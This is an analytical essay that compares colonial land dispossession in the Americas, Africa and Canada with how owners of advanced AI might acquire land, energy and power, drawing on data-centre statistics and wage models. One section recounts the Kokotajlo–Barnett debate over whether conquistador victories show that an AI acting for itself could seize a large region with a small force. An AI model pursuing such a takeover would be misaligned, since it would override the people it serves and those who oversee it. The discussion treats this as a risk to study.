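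The epidemics also damaged institutions. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war that was barely over when Pizarro arrived. In New England, villages where too many people were sick missed the corn planting or the autumn hunt, went hungry and were weaker when the next infection came. A people weakened this way also has trouble choosing negotiators, remembering boundaries and holding an alliance together.

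Populations can recover from such losses fairly quickly. Hamilton, Walker and Kesler (2014), in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America*, studied 238 surviving Indigenous populations in Brazil. All had suffered heavy mortality around the time of contact, but most were growing again within a decade. The sample excludes groups that died out, so it overstates how common recovery was. A nation whose population recovers also does not automatically regain fields that settlers have fenced and registered in the meantime.

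### South Africa and Kenya

Settlers could dispossess people on this scale without a population collapse, as they did in South Africa and Kenya. Many African peoples had long lived with smallpox and measles, and colonisation in those two countries brought no overall loss of life on the American scale.

A majority can end up with a very small share of the land, as Africans did in South Africa. When the Union of South Africa took its first census in 1911, Africans made up about two thirds of its 6 million people and whites about a fifth. The Natives Land Act of 1913 reserved roughly 7 percent of the country for Africans and, in most provinces, barred them from buying or renting land from non-Africans outside the reserves. A 1936 law raised the planned share to about 13 percent. The 7 percent figure is close to the 6 percent of former territory that Farrell and colleagues found for tribes in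 the United States. The comparison is loose, because much of the dry west had never supported many African farmers and the 1913 Act largely fixed in law what wars and purchases had already done.

Kenya had far fewer settlers. British officials kept much of the best upland for Europeans from the early 1900s, and in the 1930s a land commission set the boundaries of these White Highlands, which covered about 16,700 square miles, including forest. African reserves covered about 50,000 square miles. In 1948 the colony had about 30,000 Europeans and more than 5 million Africans, so there were roughly 350 acres of the Highlands for each European and six acres of reserve for each African.

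Neither country escaped catastrophe. Smallpox devastated the Khoekhoe around Cape Town in 1713. The Xhosa killed most of their cattle in 1856 and 1857 in response to a prophecy, tens of thousands starved, and the British gave some Xhosa land to settlers. In central Kenya, drought, smallpox and cattle disease emptied parts of the Kikuyu and Maasai country in the 1890s, and officials who arrived soon afterwards thought these areas were vacant. The African cases show that a people can lose land on this scale without losing 90 percent of its population, but they don't settle whether a temporary weakness was needed. The best evidence that it was not is the Zulu kingdom, which had suffered no comparable disaster when a British army defeated it in 1879. A commission later opened about two fifths of Zululand to white settlers.

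In South Africa, the African population survived, and white farmers and mine owners wanted workers, so millions of Africans stayed as tenants and labourers on or near land they could no longer own. In the United States, settlers worked the land themselves or with enslaved Africans, and they mostly drove the previous owners away. Owners of AGI would not need tenants or labourers, so dispossessed people could not count on even the poor living that South African farms and mines provided.

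### Central Mexico

Central Mexico is a test of whether population collapse alone was enough to make people lose their land. Estimates of its population in 1519 range from about 2 million to more than 25 million, and perhaps 1 million Indigenous people remained in the early seventeenth century. On all but the lowest estimates, the population had fallen by much more than half.

Many Indigenous towns nevertheless came out of the sixteenth century with their own councils and land they owned collectively. The Spanish Crown, which collected tribute from the towns and did not want its settlers to grow too powerful, confirmed many of the towns' titles and set up a court where they could sue Spaniards who encroached, sometimes successfully. The towns still lost a great deal. Officials moved scattered survivors into fewer settlements and granted much of the land they left to Spanish ranchers, so land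 that looked empty was at risk here too.

Another large wave of losses came in the nineteenth century, after the Indigenous population had been growing for about two hundred years. The Lerdo Law of 1856 ordered towns and the Church to give up most of the property they held as corporate bodies, and later governments favoured surveyors, railway companies and sugar planters over villages. Historians disagree about how much village land survived until the revolution of 1910, but older claims that almost all of it had gone were probably exaggerated. The timing of the losses is evidence against population decline as the main cause. Many towns that had kept land when their populations were smallest lost it after those populations recovered, because the government no longer had reason to protect it.

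Further north, too, most of the land loss came generations after the first epidemics. According to the historian Kathleen DuVal, whose work Nautilus summarises, Native people were the majority in North America until the mid-1700s and controlled most of its land for about a century after that.

### Kokotajlo, Barnett and the conquistadors

People who compare AI with the conquistadors have argued about how much of the conquistadors' success disease explains. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, noted that Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168. In the same era, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a modest lead in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a large region, and that an AI acting for itself might do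 so too.

Matthew Barnett, one of several critics, replied that disease was the main reason the Spanish won. Barnett argued that smallpox wrecked the Aztec chain of command and set off the Inca civil war. Europeans had no such advantage in Africa, and conquered most of it only in the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut the two empires' strength by 90 percent, they would still have been vastly stronger on paper than the Spanish, and that Afonso had won without any plague. Barnett objected that a state that loses 90 percent of its people can barely coordinate, so it keeps much less than a tenth of its power. Barnett also considered Afonso a poor parallel because Afonso mostly took trading ports.

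Kokotajlo accepted enough of this to add a caveat to the lesson: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading three long histories of the conquests, Kokotajlo withdrew the caveat and declared the original claims correct, partly because of the order of events in Mexico. Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage and allied with the Tlaxcalans before smallpox reached the capital, and the epidemic then killed his allies as well as his enemies.

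This chronology supports Kokotajlo's case more in Mexico than in Peru, where the epidemic and the civil war came first. Even in Mexico, the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of their capital in 1520, and smallpox struck while he was preparing to return. After the reading, Kokotajlo put Cortés's chance of winning without the epidemic at more than one in ten and possibly more than half, so disease may still have mattered a good deal. The timing also weakens Barnett's point about coordination, because the 90 percent loss took about a century and the toll was much lower when the Aztec capital fell in 1521.

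Neither side discusses land much. Cortés's victory gave Spain the tribute from central Mexico, but many towns there kept their fields for another three centuries. The conquest is better evidence of how few of their own people conquerors need. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards took part in the final assault, alongside at least 80,000 Indigenous warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled the whole region. Owners of advanced AI might likewise need many other people's help only until they had won.

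### Living people whose labour nobody needs

AI does not by itself depopulate land, and today's landowners are alive and listed in registries. Barnett suggested investigating whether AI could create devastating pandemics, which would be the literal equivalent of the epidemics in the Americas. Those epidemics mostly spread without anyone planning them, whereas human owners of AI who wanted the same effect would have to organise a mass killing, and the disease could kill them too.

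A less literal suggestion is that AGI could weaken people much as epidemics weakened nations, but without killing them. Workers whose labour nobody needs may have little bargaining power because they cannot threaten to withhold it.

This comparison understates the harm AI would do to wages. An epidemic makes the survivors' work scarce, which raises their wages, and makes their land less valuable until newcomers arrive. AGI would instead lower wages and make land more valuable. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 workers and 100 acres, if 90 workers die and nobody replaces them, each survivor's wage rises from 0.5 to about 1.6 and the rent on an acre falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. Adding AI equal to 300 workers to the original economy halved the wage and doubled the rent. Europe's history fits the epidemic case. The Black Death killed about 30 percent of Europeans, according to PRI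 (2019), and English labourers then demanded so much more pay that Parliament passed laws to hold wages down.

The reply is that living people keep their votes, their numbers and their ability to resist. Numbers did eventually matter in Africa. The Mau Mau rebels in Kenya lost their war in the 1950s, but the cost of fighting them helped persuade Britain to leave, and after independence in 1963 the new government bought out many settlers. South Africa's majority won the vote in 1994 after decades of strikes, boycotts and revolts. These changes came about sixty years after the first reservation of the highlands in Kenya and about eighty years after the 1913 Act in South Africa. Majority rule also did not return most of South Africa's land. A government audit in 2017 found that white people owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals.

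Much of the majority's power in South Africa came from its labor, because mines and factories stopped when Black workers went on strike. AGI would take away that kind of power. People would still have their votes, though these might not protect their property. They could also still resist by force or in crowds, but how well this works depends on whom a government needs to suppress them. So far, governments have had to recruit soldiers and police from the population, and some recruits refuse to fire on it. If machines could do the same work, a crowd of a million would be much less of an obstacle. An epidemic makes seizure easier by killing defenders, and automated force would do so by making each defender less effective. As long as armies and police forces depend on people who can refuse orders, humans have a protection that depopulated nations lacked, but automation could remove it without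 anybody dying.

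## Farmland then, land and energy now

Farming families on the American frontier wanted soil to plough and, unlike white farmers in South Africa, had little use for the labour of the land's previous owners. They also could not easily share the land, because people could not hunt deer on fenced wheat fields. By contrast, a fur trader in the same country would have gone out of business if the hunters had left.

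Farmers gained a great deal from the land (*L* in the earlier inequality) and very little from trade with its owners (*T*), while the reverse was true for fur traders. If this explains the dispossession, Indigenous nations should have kept their land where fur traders were in charge and lost it when farmers arrived.

### The Hudson's Bay Company's territory

That is roughly what happened in Rupert's Land, the part of North America that drains into Hudson Bay. The Hudson's Bay Company held a trade monopoly there from 1670 and, in English law, also held the land. Martin, in *How much did Canada 'pay' First Nations for the prairies?*, quotes Canada's first prime minister, John A. Macdonald, telling parliament in 1870 that the Company's charter had given it all of the land "in fee simple", meaning as outright owner.

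For two centuries the Company did little with this title beyond keeping trading posts and buying furs, and it mostly discouraged farmers. In 1857 its governor, George Simpson, told a House of Commons committee that the country was poorly suited to settlement, although ten years earlier he had published a book praising the soil in parts of it.

The large exception was the Red River valley, in what is now Manitoba. In 1811 the Company granted about 116,000 square miles there to one of its shareholders, the Earl of Selkirk, for a colony of Scottish farmers. The colonists clashed with the Métis, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent who supplied the fur trade with dried bison meat. More than twenty people died in a fight at Seven Oaks in 1816. By 1870 the settlement had about 12,000 inhabitants, most of them Métis, while hardly anyone farmed in the rest of Rupert's Land.

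By then good farmland in Canada West, today's southern Ontario, had become scarce and expensive. According to Canada History Project's *Rupert's Land*, settlers began looking to the Red River for farms, and politicians wanted the territory for a railway to the Pacific and hoped to control it before the Americans moved up the valley. The Company signed the deed of transfer on 19 November 1869. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Rupert's Land*, the transfer took effect only on 15 July 1870 because the people of Red River, whom nobody had consulted, resisted.

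Canada paid £300,000. The Company also kept about 50,000 acres around its posts and one-twentieth of the "fertile belt", the best farmland on the prairies. Library and Archives Canada's *Cultures* puts this share at about seven million acres, so the whole belt covered some 140 million. Under the terms in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, the Company could claim its share over the next fifty years, as the government laid out each district for settlement. The Company, which had depended on Indigenous hunters, now stood to gain as farmers moved in.

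Between 1871 and 1877, Canada made seven treaties with the nations between Lake Superior and the Rocky Mountains, covering nearly all of the fertile belt. Under the written terms, the nations gave up their title, though many of their descendants understand the treaties as agreements to share the land. The first treaty reserved 160 acres for each family of five, and most later ones reserved 640. An 1872 law let a single settler claim 160 acres for a ten-dollar fee. Even at the higher treaty rate, the Company's seven million acres would have been enough for the reserves of about 55,000 people. The government promised another 25 million acres to the Canadian Pacific Railway, and by 1911 the three prairie provinces had 1.3 million inhabitants.

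The timing fits the theory, since the Company's legal claim was two centuries old but the land loss began only when farmers wanted the land. But the means to take the land arrived in the same years as the motive. Canada founded a mounted police force in 1873 and had a railway across the prairies by 1885, whereas the Company never had more than a few thousand employees and could hardly have driven out its suppliers even if it had wanted to. The bison had also nearly vanished by 1880, so some nations negotiated under threat of hunger.

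The north helps separate them. After 1870 the same government ruled there, but the land was forest, bog and tundra that no farmer wanted, and Canada left most of it without treaties for decades. It made Treaty 8 in 1899, after gold had drawn prospectors north, and Treaty 11 in 1921, a year after drillers struck oil at Norman Wells on the Mackenzie River. The Cree east of James Bay, who had traded with the English since 1668, still had no treaty when Quebec announced in 1971 that it would dam their rivers for electricity. In November 1973 they won a court order to stop the work, but an appeals court suspended it a week later. In 1975 the Cree and their Inuit neighbours signed an agreement that gave them $225 million and set aside about 14,000 square kilometres for their communities, with exclusive hunting rights over a larger area. The reservoirs flooded roughly 11,000 square kilometres.

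Northern nations were therefore safe from farmers, but they lost land once outsiders wanted gold, oil or hydroelectric power. They lost less than the prairie nations because a mine or a reservoir takes part of a region, while a farming frontier takes nearly all of it. Indigenous people are still the majority across much of Canada's north.

### What data centres use

Unlike frontier settlers, owners of advanced AI have no use for family farms, but they do want electricity, cooling water, minerals, and land for the data centres that house their computers. Here they look more like the people who dammed the James Bay rivers than like the farmers or the fur traders.

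AI firms today resemble the fur traders in one way, because they depend on paying customers as the Company depended on hunters. But they need few people near their sites. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports that a typical data centre in Virginia employs about 50 people once it is built. With AGI, the firms' dependence on customers could fade, making them less like the fur traders.

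By Axios' count in August 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were set to spend more than $750 billion on capital projects in 2026, 67 percent more than in 2025, with about three quarters of it going to AI. The International Energy Agency notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and natural gas.

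Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 in 2030. Consumption by data centres built for AI grew by 50 percent in 2025. World electricity consumption that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7 percent of the total, and their share should reach about 3 percent by 2030. The share is much higher in some countries. American data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and may use almost 12 percent by 2030, while Ireland's used 21 percent in 2023, more than all its urban households combined, as UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) reports.

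Nobody keeps a total of the land under American data centres. The blogger Andy Masley estimates that they occupy about 300,000 acres now, including their grounds, and will occupy between 600,000 and a million by around 2030. This range looks high on Masley's own assumptions, since about 45 gigawatts of new capacity, at up to 3,000 acres per gigawatt, would add only 135,000 acres. Building more capacity would bring the total closer to the range. Haubert (2026), in *Data Center Sites Unseen*, reports 272 gigawatts of potential capacity across the contiguous United States, which would need about 816,000 acres at the same rate. A million acres is therefore a generous upper estimate for this decade.

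American farms covered 873,950,000 acres in 2025, 2.5 million fewer than the year before, according to USDA's *Farms and Land in Farms 2025 Summary* (2026). Data centres could not have caused much of that loss, since all those ever built in the country cover about an eighth of the acreage that farms lost that year.

| Land | Million acres | Compared with US farmland today |
|---|---|---|
| US data centres now | 0.3 | 0.03% |
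| US data centres around 2030, high estimate | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fall in US farmland from 2024 to 2025 | 2.5 | 0.3% |
| The Company's twentieth of the fertile belt | 7 | 0.8% |
| US corn grown for ethanol | 30 | 3.4% |
| Indigenous land lost under the Dawes Act | 90 | 10% |
| The whole fertile belt | 140 | 16% |

The figures for data centres exclude the land used by power plants. A United Nations University report, summarised by UNRIC, estimates that the land needed for data centres' electricity will exceed 14,500 square kilometres worldwide by 2030. That is about 3.6 million acres, somewhat more than the James Bay reservoirs flooded, and equivalent to about 0.03 percent of the world's agricultural land.

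Individual districts are affected much more than the national averages suggest. About 87 percent of existing American data centres are in urban areas, but 67 percent of planned ones will be in rural areas, according to Pew figures cited in *Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026). A modern AI site needs 500 to 800 acres, and some need far more. Epoch AI, a research group that measures sites from satellite images, puts Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 4.2 square miles, or about 2,700 acres. Near Hereford, Texas, a rancher who attended Google's presentation of a project there told The Texas Tribune (2026) that it could eventually cover more than 180,000 acres, including its wind and solar farms. The first phase of the data centre alone will take 3,700 acres. The rancher's estimate may be far too high, and cattle can graze under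 wind turbines, but it shows how much the total depends on the power source.

Water follows the same pattern. In 2023, American data centres used less than 1 percent as much water as the country's farms used for irrigation, according to figures from Axios. In the dry High Plains of Texas, though, farmers are already draining the Ogallala Aquifer faster than rain refills it. Robert Mace, a water expert at Texas State University's Meadows Center, told the Tribune that a data centre would not immediately dry up a neighbour's well but might shorten the aquifer's useful life from, say, 30 years to 25.

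AI hardware also needs minerals, often from countries with weak environmental oversight, while the United States and China have more than 90 percent of specialised AI computing capacity. Compared with American landowners, people who live above those minerals are in a position closer to that of the northern nations whose land held gold and oil.

### Effects on prices

Residential electricity rates rose by 21.4 percent between 2020 and 2024 in American counties with at least ten data centres and by 15.7 percent in counties with none, according to a National Association of Realtors survey reported in Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026). Data centres may not have caused this gap, since counties that attract them differ from the others in many ways.

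Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to isolate the effect. They predicted each county's data-centre growth from its distance to early long-distance fibre-optic lines and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. They then compared changes between 1995 and 2020. In counties whose data centres had accumulated about 2.7 times as much revenue, house prices rose by 18 percentage points more, compared with an average rise of 109 percent. Electricity prices also rose more, by about a quarter of the average county's increase.

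The effect on electricity disappears when Alvarez and colleagues compare counties only with others in the same state. The original result may have come from other differences between states, or grids and regulators may spread the cost across a whole state, so that neighbouring counties pay much the same whether or not they have data centres. The effect on house prices remains, at about 14 points. But house prices would probably have boomed anyway in places with many college graduates in 1980, so some of the estimated effect may not be due to data centres. The figures also stop in 2020, before most AI data centres existed.

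Axios reports that the price PJM, the largest American grid operator, pays to secure enough generating capacity has risen elevenfold in a few years, and that utilities pass this on in monthly bills. The IEA points out that new demand can also lower bills where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs. Regulators partly decide who pays. White and colleagues explain that in regulated states such as Virginia, a utility can build plants and lines for data centres and, with approval, recover the cost from all customers or only from particular ones.

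Land prices can jump more sharply. In 2025 Amazon paid $700 million for 188 acres in Northern Virginia, about $3.7 million an acre. A homebuilder had put the site together for $51 million and planned to build about 500 houses there.

### Being outbid and being dispossessed

Cheyenne Buerger grows cotton and wheat near Haskell, Texas, on about 6,000 acres that the family has farmed for more than a century. Buerger also rented a few hundred acres from a landlord, who sold 600 acres to a buyer acting for a Google data centre. The Tribune reports that Buerger had 60 days to finish the crop and leave. In Kentucky, a developer who would not give a name offered Tim Grosser $10 million for a 250-acre farm, five times what Grosser had paid thirty years earlier. Grosser refused, according to Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (2026).

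When people are outbid for something they need, the owner gets the money, and those who had been renting it or hoping to buy it go without. Dispossession, by contrast, is a loss to the owner. Rising demand from AI harms Buerger as a tenant but enriches Buerger's landlord, whereas seizure would have harmed the landlord.

Many people are at risk of being outbid. The 2024 survey behind AgWeb's *The $1.7 Trillion Landlord* found that American landlords rent out 347.8 million acres for farming, about two fifths of all farmland. Higher house prices hurt renters and first-time buyers in the same way. Arkansas Farm Bureau's *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture* notes that a farmer who sells to a data centre can defer tax by buying farmland elsewhere, which may push up prices in places that have no data centres.

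Masley thinks that sympathy for the people priced out has led others to overlook the gains to everyone else, because land is most of what many farmers own and a data centre makes it more valuable. Masley is right about the effect on owners, apart from higher property taxes, which many states limit by taxing farmland on what it can grow. But tenants don't gain when land values rise, and the worry about AI is mostly about people who own very little.

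Indigenous nations owned their land but rarely received competing offers for it. Only the Crown, and later only the United States, could lawfully buy it. That buyer also had an army, so it could pay far less than the land was worth to settlers. A Kentucky farmer who can choose between several bidders, or refuse them all, is in a much stronger position.

Owners of AI also have less to gain from seizing land than a settler did. Someone who can buy land saves only its price by seizing it, so seizure makes financial sense only if the cost of taking the land plus the expected penalty is less than that price. By Axios' figures, an average new data centre of 62 megawatts costs $2.1 billion or more. At 1,500 to 3,000 acres per gigawatt, it would need between 93 and 186 acres. At the $40,000 an acre that Grosser refused, the land would cost less than $8 million, or under half a percent of the project.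 That saving is too small to justify risking a lawsuit, let alone violence. At Amazon's price in Virginia, land for the same centre could cost hundreds of millions, but prices are that high only in a few crowded markets.

The main constraints on data centres are permission and electricity. Among data-centre executives, 44 percent report waits of more than four years for electricity from utilities, and political opposition affected at least 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. Pressure on unwilling landowners therefore tends to come through public authorities, including through compulsory purchase for power lines. In *The Land Beneath Artificial Intelligence*, Bater (2026) asks Pennsylvania to reform this use of compulsory purchase. In Virginia, Caroline County is trying to take 11 acres from the farmer Cory Garrett for a plant to draw river water. AgWeb's *Land Rush* reports that about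 a third of the water would cool a data centre. Unlike Grosser, who turned down the developer, Garrett could not simply refuse the county.

Electricity and groundwater complicate the distinction. Farmers may own their land and still have to compete with data centres for power. American farms' spending on electricity was on course to be 48 percent higher in 2026 than in 2019, though general inflation accounts for part of that. Texas law allows landowners to pump the water beneath their own land even if this drains the supply under neighbouring land. A farmer whose well fails because of a data centre has lost essential water without selling it, and without anyone taking property in the legal sense.

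The autarky guarantee assumes that people keep what they have. Dispossession breaks that condition, but being outbid does not. A tenant's fallback never included the landlord's field, so the guaranteed minimum is the same after the landlord sells. The remedies also differ. Cash payments or shares in AI firms would help a tenant who cannot afford the new rent, but they would not protect an owner from seizure, and strict property rights would not help the tenant.

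### Barnett's forecast

Current acreage is a poor basis for predicting what happens in a world where AI can do every job and its owners keep building more AI. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) argues that land and energy would eventually hold wages down. Barnett puts the chance that human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about 1 in 3 by 2045 and 2 in 3 by 2125.

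The argument uses a standard formula for output,

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *N*^*c*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is now labour of every kind, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *N* is land or another fixed input. The exponents are positive and add up to one. As in Restrepo's model, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which here is *a* × *Y*/*L*.

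If AGI, which counts as labour here, spreads faster than anyone can build factories and railways, each worker has less equipment to use and wages fall. Barnett sees this danger in the next few decades. Shortages of transformers, turbines and grid connections in 2026 show how slowly the stock of physical equipment can grow. But AIs run on the same electricity, so those shortages also slow their spread. The IEA thinks that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

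Over a longer period people and machines can build more capital, but they cannot build more land in the same way. Suppose labour and capital both grow *m*-fold, technology improves *g*-fold and land stays fixed. Wages then change by a factor of

*g*/*m*^*c*.

If land receives 5 percent of income (*c* = 0.05), a millionfold growth in labour and capital halves wages with no change in technology, and technology only has to double to offset this. If land receives 20 percent, technology has to improve about sixteenfold. Wages can therefore rise for a long time while AIs multiply, as wages did after the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett considers this plausible for many years after AGI arrives.

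Barnett expects wages to fall eventually because technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs lowers wages. In a purely human economy, wages stop falling at subsistence, because people who cannot eat die or have fewer children, and labour becomes scarce again. With AGI, they stop falling at the cost of running an AI, which could be much lower than the cost of keeping a person alive.

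Comparative advantage does not prevent this, since a person can gain from trade and still earn too little to buy food.

Barnett's formula also has a less comforting implication for people who have to rent the land that feeds them. The rent on an acre is *c* × *Y*/*N*, so the number of acres that a wage can rent is

(*a*/*c*) × (*N*/*L*).

Technology (*A*) does not affect how much land a worker can afford, because it raises rents as much as wages. But a thousandfold increase in labour cuts that amount to a thousandth. American cropland today rents for about $160 an acre a year, so a worker on $60,000 could rent 375 acres, and one good acre can feed a person. A 375-fold increase in effective labour would leave the worker able to rent only one acre, and the long-run estimates of computing power that Restrepo cites would allow for a far larger increase.

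The main reply, from Restrepo, is that AI would expand the supply of energy and usable land. Higher yields are the clearest example, since halving the land a crop needs has the same effect as doubling the land available to grow it. Masley reports that American corn yields rose from 24 bushels an acre in the 1930s to 180 in 2024, and that total farmland has shrunk for decades while harvests grew. AI could also design food production that needs little soil, or put its own computers in deserts, at sea or in space, where nobody farms.

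Energy has even more room to grow. Masley calculates that solar panels on the land now used to grow corn for ethanol would generate about 11,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than eleven times what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to consume in 2030. It would be a long time before physical limits on land or sunlight forced AI's owners to compete with farmers.

The reply is convincing for the next few decades and much weaker after that. Data-centre electricity use is set to double in about five years. If it kept doubling at that pace, which nobody predicts, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface in little more than a century. Growth will presumably slow well before then, for lack of money or of uses for more computers. Still, this gives some idea of why Barnett's odds rise so much between 2045 and 2125. The odds are Barnett's judgement, since the formula doesn't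 determine how fast AIs will multiply or when technology will stall.

Barnett stresses that people's welfare need not depend on wages, since they could live well on dividends, government payments or charity. Barnett is broadly optimistic that they will, especially if AI systems go on supporting human well-being, but does not rule out expropriation or violent revolution. People who lost their wealth that way could not live on wages, and without property they could be outbid even for food. Someone who still owned an acre could live on it or on the rent, but as its value rose, the owners of AI would have a stronger motive to take it, as in the earlier worked example.

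## Racial ideology and cultural distance

Many white Georgians in the 1820s regarded their Cherokee neighbours as savages, and state law soon barred Cherokee witnesses from testifying in cases that involved whites. Owners of advanced AI do not generally think of other people that way. This difference matters if contempt led settlers to take Indigenous nations' land, but much less if settlers wanted the land first and found reasons to despise its owners later.

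"Racism" can cover three separate attitudes here. Hostility is wanting people harmed or gone, whether or not one gains by it. Indifference is giving their losses no weight. The third is a theory of ownership that holds that the people on the land do not really own it or do not use it properly. Someone can believe this without disliking them.

The earlier inequality can show how they differ. Let *H* be the value that the stronger side puts on harming or removing the weaker one for its own sake, and *M* its moral reluctance to do so. Seizure then appeals to the stronger side when

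*L* + *H* − *C* − *P* − *M* > *T*.

A hostile party has a large *H* and may attack even at a loss. For an indifferent party, *H* and *M* are both zero and the inequality reduces to its original form, so the argument so far has required only indifference. A theory of ownership lowers *M* by easing the taker's conscience and lowers *P* by giving judges and voters a reason not to object.

### Cause or excuse

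*Race and Manifest Destiny* (Horsman, 1981) traces how white Americans' beliefs about race hardened as settlers took Native land. Until the Revolution, Americans who praised the Anglo-Saxons were mostly praising their political institutions, which other peoples could in principle learn. From the 1810s they increasingly praised an inborn superiority, and Horsman thinks that by the 1840s most of them accepted a ranking of races with Anglo-Saxons at the top. According to Blevins's summary of the book, they often used this ranking to justify Indian removal, slavery and the war with Mexico.

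The dates make it hard to treat the full-blown racial theory as the original cause of dispossession. Before the theory had fully developed, for example, Indigenous nations had ceded most of Ohio after an American army defeated them at Fallen Timbers in 1794. Horsman also argues that conquering a continent helped produce the theory. But a theory that begins as an excuse for taking land can later become a cause of it. A reviewer of Horsman's book in the Virginia Quarterly Review described how a country that keeps excusing single wrongs ends up with a policy.

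Wolfe argues in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that settlers' main motive was territory, not race. The best evidence is how white Americans classified people of mixed ancestry. They counted anyone with an African ancestor as Black, which gave slaveholders more slaves, but counted Indians with any white ancestor as less Indian, which left fewer people with a claim to land. Contempt alone would not explain this difference, but the interests of slaveholders and settlers do.

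Theories of ownership also changed with the balance of power. The legal historian Stuart Banner found that English colonists generally treated Indigenous people as owners and bought land from them. As settlers grew stronger, they recognised fewer Indigenous land rights, and in 1823 the Supreme Court held that Indigenous nations had only a right of occupancy. Foner (2006), reviewing *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, objects that Banner plays down the violence. Banner claims that Americans got much more land by purchase than by conquest but gives no figures, and Foner asks whether a paid treaty after a battle like Fallen Timbers counts as purchase or conquest. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't undermine Banner's chronology. Wolfe's comparison with Australia also supports that chronology. Britain signed treaties in North America, where European powers competed for Indigenous allies, but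 recognised no Aboriginal land rights in Australia, where it had no serious rival.

### The Cherokee removal

The Cherokee homeland covered parts of Georgia, Alabama, Tennessee and North Carolina. The Cherokee had always grown corn, and by the early 1800s they had a European-style farm economy. Some of the richest Cherokee owned Black slaves. In 1821 Sequoyah, a Cherokee who could not read any language, devised symbols for the 86 sounds of the Cherokee language. Within a few years, according to *Indian Removal and the Cherokee Cases* (Crepelle, 2025), the Cherokee literacy rate was three times that of their white neighbours. The Cherokee adopted a constitution with three branches of government in 1827 and started a bilingual newspaper in 1828.

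The constitution infuriated Georgia's leaders. The federal government had promised in 1802 to end all Indigenous land rights within the state, in return for Georgia's claims further west, and officials had assumed that the Cherokee would fade away or sell. Wolfe thinks Cherokee farms and the written constitution provoked Georgia more than any supposed savagery did, because they showed that the Cherokee meant to stay. Georgians also stood to gain from taking the land. White settlers there would add to the state's political power and help protect slavery. The state could not run a railway through the territory without Cherokee consent, and in 1828 prospectors found gold there.

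Georgia's legislature declared Cherokee law void, put the territory under state law and claimed the gold mines. In May 1830 the House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act, which provided for voluntary exchanges of land. The vote was 101 to 97, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so two changed votes would have defeated the Act. In 1832 Georgia raffled off Cherokee farms and gold lots to its white citizens while the owners still lived on them. The Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but President Andrew Jackson did not enforce the ruling.

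In December 1835 a small Cherokee faction signed a removal treaty at New Echota. American officials knew that it did not represent the Cherokee government, and the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. By Crepelle's figures, 15,665 of about 16,000 Cherokee signed a protest to Congress. In May 1838 General Winfield Scott arrived with 7,000 troops, who drove families from their homes into stockades. Looters followed the soldiers, burned houses, took the cattle and dug up graves for silver. About a quarter of the nation died on the journey to what is now Oklahoma.

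The Cherokee lost their land even though they had closed much of the cultural distance between themselves and white Georgians. The theory that Indians merely roamed over their land doesn't explain the loss either. John Quincy Adams, Jackson's predecessor, believed this theory, yet he insisted that removal required treaties and refused when Georgia urged him to censure the Cherokee for adopting a constitution. Georgia's politicians kept pushing for removal although the Cherokee were visibly farming. Some opponents switched arguments and said that intermarriage and new customs meant the Cherokee were no longer real Indians.

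Race still mattered because it made land easier to seize. Cherokee farmers could not testify against white squatters, so the courts gave them little protection, and the squatters knew it. But Wolfe doubts that race decided who had to leave. Thousands of Choctaw stayed in Mississippi as individual landowners and American citizens, and one of their chiefs, Greenwood LeFlore, later had a career in state politics. Wolfe concludes that white Americans objected to tribes holding land collectively. The Creek experience makes this doubtful as a general rule. The historians Lee and Saunt discuss how many Creek families received individual plots under an 1832 treaty, then lost them to speculators who used debt, intimidation and impersonation.

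### Jefferson's policy and Jackson's

In *The case for AI property rights* (2025), Guive Assadi of the AI company Mechanize puts more of the blame on hostility. Assadi argues that AIs acting for themselves would rarely gain by seizing everything people own. The dispossession of Native Americans looks like a counterexample, so Assadi contrasts Thomas Jefferson's policy with Jackson's. Jefferson wanted Indigenous nations to take up modern farming, which would let them live on much less land and sell the rest. Jackson abandoned this policy, in Assadi's view, out of racism and because the government lacked the police to keep white intruders out. Other nations then had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars that followed were more damaging to Americans.

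In Filan's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi said that under the Jeffersonian plan, Native nations would have kept perhaps a tenth of their land and received ploughs or training in exchange for the rest. Assadi called this a "semi-coerced sale" and considers it economically rational, but does not claim that it was just.

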